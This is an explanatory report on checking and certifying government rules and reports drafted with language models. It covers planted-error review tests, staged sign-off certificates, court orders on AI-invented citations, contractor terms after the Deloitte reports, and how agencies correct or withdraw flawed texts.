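The reviewers found 14 of the 20 planted errors, or 70%. Suppose they also found 21 genuine errors. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, the draft originally had about 21 / 0.7 = 30 genuine errors, and nine remain. This estimate is rough because only 20 errors were planted. The true detection rate could be from about 46% to 88%, which would leave between three and 25 genuine errors. The estimate is too low if the genuine errors were harder to find than the planted ones.

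The breakdown is more useful than the total. This ministry should have someone compare the draft with a previously prepared list of exceptions and studies, then repeat the test, rather than give its reviewers more time to check numbers, which they already do well. It can also give the altered copy to a second model to see whether that model finds what the staff missed. Afterwards, staff should transfer the genuine corrections to the original draft and destroy the altered copy, so that no planted error reaches the published rule.

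Good results might tempt an agency to stop checking. Lijo works out how much evidence would justify stopping. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of a model's drafts contain an error, an agency would have to check about 300 drafts of the same kind in full and find no errors. A ministry that makes 20 rules a year would need 15 years to check that many, and it would have to start again whenever it changed the model.

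## Signing off, and correcting errors after publication

After the review, someone with legal authority approves the text, which makes the rule law. In most systems, however, the signer does not have to state which sources staff opened or who compared the clauses with the statute.

### Who can approve a rule

A statute usually gives the power to make rules to a named office-holder, such as "the Secretary". US courts presume that this person may delegate it to subordinates unless Congress indicated otherwise. In 2019 the Pacific Legal Foundation, which litigates against regulators, found that officials whom the Senate had not confirmed had issued about 70% of HHS's rules from 2001 to 2017. In September 2020 the health secretary, Alex Azar, reserved for himself the power to sign new rules.

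The presumption does not cover outsiders. In 2004 the D.C. Circuit rejected the Federal Communications Commission's attempt to let state regulators decide which network parts telephone companies had to share with competitors. The judges worried that accountability blurs when an agency hands its decisions to outsiders. A consulting firm is also an outsider, and a language model is not an official, so they can write drafts but not approve them.

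A valid signature does not prove that the right person made the decision. In the UK, officials can usually act in a minister's name, but a statute may require the minister to decide personally. In 2020 the Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in Northern Ireland in the 1970s. A junior minister had signed the order detaining him, as the legislation allowed, but the decision was reserved to the Secretary of State, who had not considered the case.

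### What the signer asserts

The Office of the Federal Register publishes a US rule only if an official has signed it and given a name and title. By signing, the official issues the document but does not certify that they have read it or that anyone has checked its evidence.

Some parts of the process already require more. A US agency can skip the full analysis of a rule's effects on small businesses only if its head certifies that the rule will not significantly affect many of them, and the agency must publish the factual basis. A UK minister who approves an impact assessment signs a statement that they have read it and that it gives a reasonable view of the likely costs and benefits. A senior official and a minister both confirm that the memorandum explaining a statutory instrument "meets the required standard", but that phrase does not show whether either of them opened a source. The House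 of Lords committee that examines these instruments has often complained about poor memoranda.

### Signing in stages

No minister could personally open 300 sources, and a minister who certified having done so would probably be wrong. Asking each person to certify only the work they did is more honest. US companies faced the same difficulty after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made their chief executives personally certify financial reports, and many began to collect signed statements from the managers responsible for each part.

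| Signer | Certifies | Does not certify |
|---|---|---|
| Drafter | That the provenance record lists every passage a model wrote or changed | That those passages are correct |
| Source checker | That every source exists, and that those they opened support the sentences citing them | That the evidence is complete |
| Lawyer | That the statute permits each clause, and that definitions, duties and cross-references work | That the facts in the preamble are right |
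| Policy lead | That the text does what officials decided, answers the significant comments and deals with contrary evidence | That each citation is accurate |
| Signing official | That they have read the rule and its reasons, know the unresolved points and adopt the text | That they repeated the other checks |

Before the last signature, somebody should read down the right-hand column and confirm that another signer has covered each gap.

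Everyone must sign the same version. In South Africa, someone seems to have added the immigration white paper's reference list after the text was finished, so a certificate signed before then would not have covered it. Software can compare the final text with the version each person signed, and any changed passage should go back to that person. The EU's highest court enforced a similar principle in 1994, when it annulled a cartel decision partly because the European Commission's staff had altered the text after the commissioners adopted it. The court allowed only corrections of spelling and grammar after adoption.

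The danger of staged signing is that everyone relies on somebody else to check. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (2026), by Alberto Rodriguez of Brooklyn Law School, describes two court cases in which this happened. In 2023 a lawyer for Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, filed a motion citing three invented cases. Cohen had supplied them, but the lawyer assumed that a respected colleague had found them. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge issued an order that the husband's lawyer had written and that relied on cases that do not exist. The judge was in much the same position as a minister who receives a finished draft.

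The signing official should therefore open a few sources too. Suppose 60 sources support the main claims and the official picks five at random. If the source checker barely looked and 18 of the 60 are bad, the official has an 84% chance of finding at least one. If the checker was careful and only six are bad, the chance is 42%. The sample is a reasonable test of whether the checker was careful, but it can't replace the checker's work.

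### A model certificate

The certificate for the housing ministry's deposit rule could fit on one page:

> **Return of Deposits Regulation, version 14.** *Drafter:* I recorded every passage that a language model wrote or changed. The log is in the rule's file. *Source checker:* I confirmed that all 300 sources exist. I compared 112 of them with the text, including the 60 behind the main claims, and did not open the other 188. *Lawyer:* I found a power in the Act for every section and checked each definition and cross-reference against the whole regulation. *Policy lead:* The text carries out the decisions of 11 June. I searched for evidence against a 21-day deadline, and part 3 of the preamble discusses that evidence. *Signing official:* I read the regulation and the preamble and opened five sources. I adopt both texts, knowing that nobody has tested how long repair invoices take.

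Because the certificate gives numbers, others can more easily show when it is false. Its admissions also make it easier to sign honestly. A statement that the signer had "reviewed the document for accuracy" would have neither advantage.

The ministry should use this form for every rule, because staff may not know or admit that a model supplied a reference. Publishing the certificate with the rule would show commenters which evidence received the least attention, though the ministry could list junior officials by job title instead of name.

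### What courts have required of lawyers

Courts offer the closest precedent, because lawyers also sign long documents with many citations that other people, and now models, may have prepared. Judge Brantley Starr in Texas issued the first standing order on AI use in court filings in 2023, and hundreds of judges have since adopted rules or guidance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025).

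Judge Wendy Berger of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued such an order, *In re* (2026), in Jacksonville on 2 April 2026. Everyone who files a document must certify either that they drafted it without generative AI or that a person checked whatever the AI drafted. The second certificate covers AI language "even if later edited by a human", which closes a gap in the European Commission's ban on copying output directly. It also covers whether each authority exists and whether the filing describes it accurately. Judge Berger can strike out a filing without the certificate, and a party that repeatedly fails to comply can lose the case. The Law Reporters' *US Judge Urges Nationwide Rule to Curb Fake AI-generated Case Citations* (2026) describes the order as the whole court's, but it binds only people who appear before Judge Berger.

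Judge Anne-Leigh Gaylord Moe, in Orlando, went further in a single case on 27 May. The same court's *Standing Order Requiring Disclosure of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) requires the signer to copy one of two certificates word for word, under penalty of perjury. Signers who used AI must describe how and swear that they personally read every case, and they cannot blame someone else who wrote the draft. Those who did not use AI must still acknowledge a duty to read each case, so the verification duty is almost the same either way.

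| Rule | Must the signer disclose AI use? | What the signer certifies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge Berger, Florida | Yes | That a person checked the AI's language and citations |
| Judge Moe, Florida | Yes, with a description | That they read every case themselves |
| Judge Cronan, New York | Yes | Whether they checked the filing and, in detail, how |
| Judge Broderick, New York | Yes | That they verified AI-drafted passages; nothing if they used AI only for research |
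| New York bankruptcy court | No | Nothing about AI, though they must verify computer-generated content |
| Florida Supreme Court | No | That the authorities "exist and are accurately cited" |

Judge Broderick's exception for research is odd, because a lawyer who asks a chatbot for supporting cases and then writes the brief by hand can still cite invented cases.

The Florida Supreme Court made its rule in response to local orders like these in the state's own courts. Esquire Solutions' *Florida Trial Courts Demand Disclosure of AI Use in Pleadings* reports that Broward County's courts, for example, had since January required filers who used AI to certify that they had independently verified every citation and all AI-drafted language. In the Florida Supreme Court's *In re* (2026), dated 28 May, the justices called the local orders reasonable but said they had created a patchwork. They barred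 lower state courts from requiring AI disclosures or certificates. Instead, they added one item to what every signer already represents to the court, such as having read the document. The item applies to all filings, so a judge does not have to determine whether a false citation came from a machine.

The next day Patricia Barksdale, a federal magistrate judge in Jacksonville, proposed a similar sentence for Rule 11 of the federal civil rules in *Rules Suggestion* (Barksdale, 2026). Under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a filing already certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments and facts have proper support. A committee was due to consider the proposal in October, and no decision was publicly known by early December. The Judicial Conference of the United States' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026), published in August, does not include the proposal, but may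 have come too early to do so.

### Whether certificates work

No publicly known study has measured whether certificates reduce false citations, and the indirect evidence is discouraging. Martinson (2025) reported in *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* that fake citations persisted while judges' orders on AI multiplied. The Eastern District of Texas, which had reminded only people without lawyers to verify AI output, decided to extend the duty to everyone after seeing more misuse, according to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*. By June 2026, Damien Charlotin's database listed more than 1,500 court cases worldwide involving AI hallucinations, according to Claims Journal's *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026). National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules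 Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) concludes that the fragmented approach has done little.

That conclusion is plausible but unproven. Lawyers' use of AI grew over the same period, and the database can include only the errors that courts noticed. A fairer test would compare judges in the same courthouse, where clerks assign most cases at random and only some judges require a certificate.

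Rodriguez explains the failure through deterrence theory, in which a penalty works if it is certain, severe and swift. In the 50 federal cases he collected, fines on individual lawyers ranged from $250 to $7,500. If a lawyer saves $1,500 worth of time by not checking, a $7,500 fine outweighs the saving only when the chance of getting it is above 20%, and a $250 fine never does. Some lawyers also had to pay their opponents' costs, in one case more than $85,000, but a rational lawyer who expected not to be caught would still skip the check.

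Officials do not pay fines, so an agency would have to deter careless sign-offs mainly by making them likely to be caught. It could have someone reopen a sample of the sources listed in each certificate, or give officials drafts with planted errors to see whether they find them.

Opponents also say that certificates duplicate existing duties. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in New Orleans, decided not to adopt a proposed rule on AI in filings, and several law scholars told Law360, for *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*, that they agreed. In *a positive step* (Langham, 2026), a Florida compensation judge points out that the state's courts already had full authority to punish bad filings. The objection is strong for lawyers because, under Rule 11, signing a filing already certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry. It is weaker for rule writers, because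 an official who signs a regulation makes no comparable statement.

The most serious objection is that people will sign certificates by habit. Hospitals use a similar safeguard, the surgical safety checklist. In 2009 researchers reported that a checklist had cut the death rate from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals. When 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted checklists, they reported nearly full compliance, but the death rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been due to chance. Surgery is very different from checking footnotes, but the Ontario result suggests that a completed form is weak evidence of a careful check.

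Judge Cronan's requirement to describe each step is the best defence among the court rules against signing certificates out of habit, although a model could write a convincing description in seconds. Page numbers and counts are riskier to invent because a colleague can check them. Even if certificates prevent few errors, they show an agency which check failed. South Africa's communications department had to investigate to find that out.

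### Text bought from consultants

Two of the eight cases of faulty documents were Deloitte reports that governments had paid for and published. US procurement rules allow contractors to help develop regulations but not to determine their content. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, the Administrative Conference of the United States advised agencies to adopt and publish written policies on using contractors in rulemaking, and to disclose a contractor's role where the work comes close to decisions that only officials may make. An agency that followed this advice would tell the public that a contractor had worked on a rule, but it would need contract terms on model use to find out whether the contractor had used a model.

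| Term | What the supplier agrees to | Why the agency needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Name each model it or a subcontractor used, and for which passages, before delivery | Deloitte Australia disclosed its use of GPT-4o only in the revised report |
| Source files | Deliver a copy or link and a page number for every citation, with spreadsheets, prompts and raw outputs | Staff can check the evidence without finding it again |
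| Audit | Keep its records for as long as the agency relies on the text, and let officials inspect them | The agency may have to defend the text years later |
| Certificate | Have a named person certify the source checks | "Deloitte" cannot explain what an individual opened |
| Repayment | Accept that the agency holds back part of the fee until the sources pass, and refund more if errors surface later | The Australian department recovered only the last instalment |
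| Correction | Correct errors publicly within days and pay for any new consultation they cause | The public should not bear the cost |

Checking references costs little compared with the fee, though a supplier may object that these terms raise the price. The first version of Deloitte's Australian review had 141 references. At ten minutes each and A$300 an hour, opening all of them would have cost about A$7,000, less than 2% of the A$440,000 fee. The agency should still make its own checks, because its officials will sign the text and courts will not accept the contractor's mistake as an excuse.

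Governments mostly leave such terms to individual buyers. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes optional contract clauses on suppliers' use of AI, and UK guidance has offered buyers optional questions for bidders since 2024. An OMB memorandum of April 2025 on buying AI suggests that US agencies consider requiring contractors to disclose their use of AI. It is unclear how much the Deloitte reports led any of these governments to change their contracts.

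### Correct, reopen or withdraw

If an error surfaces after publication, the agency should ask whether it affected the reasons for the decision and whether the public relied on it.

| Response | Did the error affect the reasons? | Did the public rely on it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent edit | No | No | A misspelt author's name, fixed minutes after a policy paper goes online |
| Marked correction | No | Perhaps | An invented study behind a background remark |
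| Reopened comment period | Yes, for some proposals | Yes, in their comments | A false estimate that 400,000 tenants would benefit |
| Withdrawal | Yes, or nobody can tell | Yes, but the text is not yet law | South Africa's draft AI policy |
| Repeal or replacement | Yes, for a rule in force | Yes, by planning around it | A limit that rests only on a nonexistent study |

Editing a published document without notice is rarely justified, because it causes suspicion. When the White House repeatedly replaced the file of its children's health report in one day, reporters compared the versions. A dated correction note takes little effort, and it should give the old wording, the new wording and any conclusion that depended on the mistake.

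An agency cannot quietly edit a published US rule, because changes to the Federal Register are published as separate documents. British departments can use a correction slip for a trivial error in a statutory instrument. For a real defect, they make a new instrument, which they give free of charge to people known to have received the faulty one.

US agencies also have little power to change a rule's substance by calling the change a correction. The EPA tried this after deciding that its published rule on PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, contained a mistake. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit held that the agency had to seek public comment first. An agency can skip comment only if it has good cause, as with a genuine typing error. In 2022 the same court ruled that the Department of Agriculture could not simply withdraw a rule on the abuse of show horses, even though the Federal Register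 had made it available for public inspection but not yet printed it. Errors are therefore easiest to fix before the text leaves the agency.

Withdrawing a policy document can be slow too. Malatsi announced the withdrawal of South Africa's draft AI policy in April 2026, but the Cabinet approved it only in June, a week before the formal notice, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). A government could avoid that delay by letting the responsible minister suspend a consultation at once and ask the Cabinet to confirm the suspension afterwards.

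Withdrawing a draft does not always change the policy behind it. The South African draft was based on an August 2024 framework that remains in place, and the law firm Fasken, in *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All*, expects the new draft to take much the same direction.

### Requests under the Information Quality Act

People outside government can also request a correction under the Information Quality Act. OMB told agencies in 2019 to answer such requests within 120 days. If the agency refuses, the person can appeal, but only to the same agency. In 2006 a federal appeals court dismissed a salt industry lawsuit over government health advice because the Act gave the industry no legal right to a correction.

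Agencies generally treat a request to correct a proposed rule as a comment on it, so the correction process adds little there. It is more useful for reports that never go out for comment. Katherine Keyes could have asked for the removal of the invented paper that the children's health report attributed to her, which is about the easiest correction an agency could be asked to make. But an article by NOTUS led to a correction within a day.

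### What happened to the South African officials

When Malatsi withdrew the AI policy, he promised "consequence management" for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance. EWN's *Malatsi says there’ll be consequences for those responsible* reports that the department had assumed contributors would act with professional integrity and that the minister spoke of "a feeling of being misled". By 7 May the communications and home affairs departments had together suspended four officials, according to Legaltech News' *South Africa Investigates How AI Helped Draft AI Policy* (2026).

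At the end of May, the communications department told Parliament that disciplinary hearings would begin within weeks and that it intended to finish within 60 days, Moonstone reported. ITWeb reported that the committee was not satisfied with the explanation or the remedies. ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reported that the investigation was still under way in mid-June. By early December, no outcome was publicly known for any of the four officials.

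The department said it was not treating the use of AI as misconduct in itself. It objected that staff had not disclosed the use or verified the sources. But it began to formalise its rules on disclosure and checking only after the scandal, and has since said that it is enforcing an internal policy on AI use. In September Malatsi gave his own account of the failure, which supplied the headline of *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026). Officials always had a general duty to be careful, but it is hard to discipline two people fairly for missing a check that nobody had assigned. Staged certificates would have assigned the check to one named person, and the department could have asked whether they did it.

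People who run disciplinary hearings also need to check their sources. Moyo (2026) reports in *AI hallucinations strike again at SA courts* that in July a South African labour court halted a hearing against three municipal employees. The judge found preliminary evidence that the hearing's chairperson may have relied on invented legal authorities in two rulings.

Harsh penalties may also discourage staff from admitting mistakes while there is still time to fix them. Judge Moe gave the parties ten days to withdraw earlier filings that might break the rules. Similarly, in US aviation, pilots who report an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Rodriguez, however, would end the existing grace period for invented citations in court filings, because lawyers who know they can withdraw a filing have less reason to check it first.

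That argument is weaker inside an agency, where a draft harms nobody until it is published. Officials who report that they used a model without disclosing it, or cited a source they never opened, should face no discipline if they do so before the signing official approves the text. This protection should not extend to an official who signs a false certificate.
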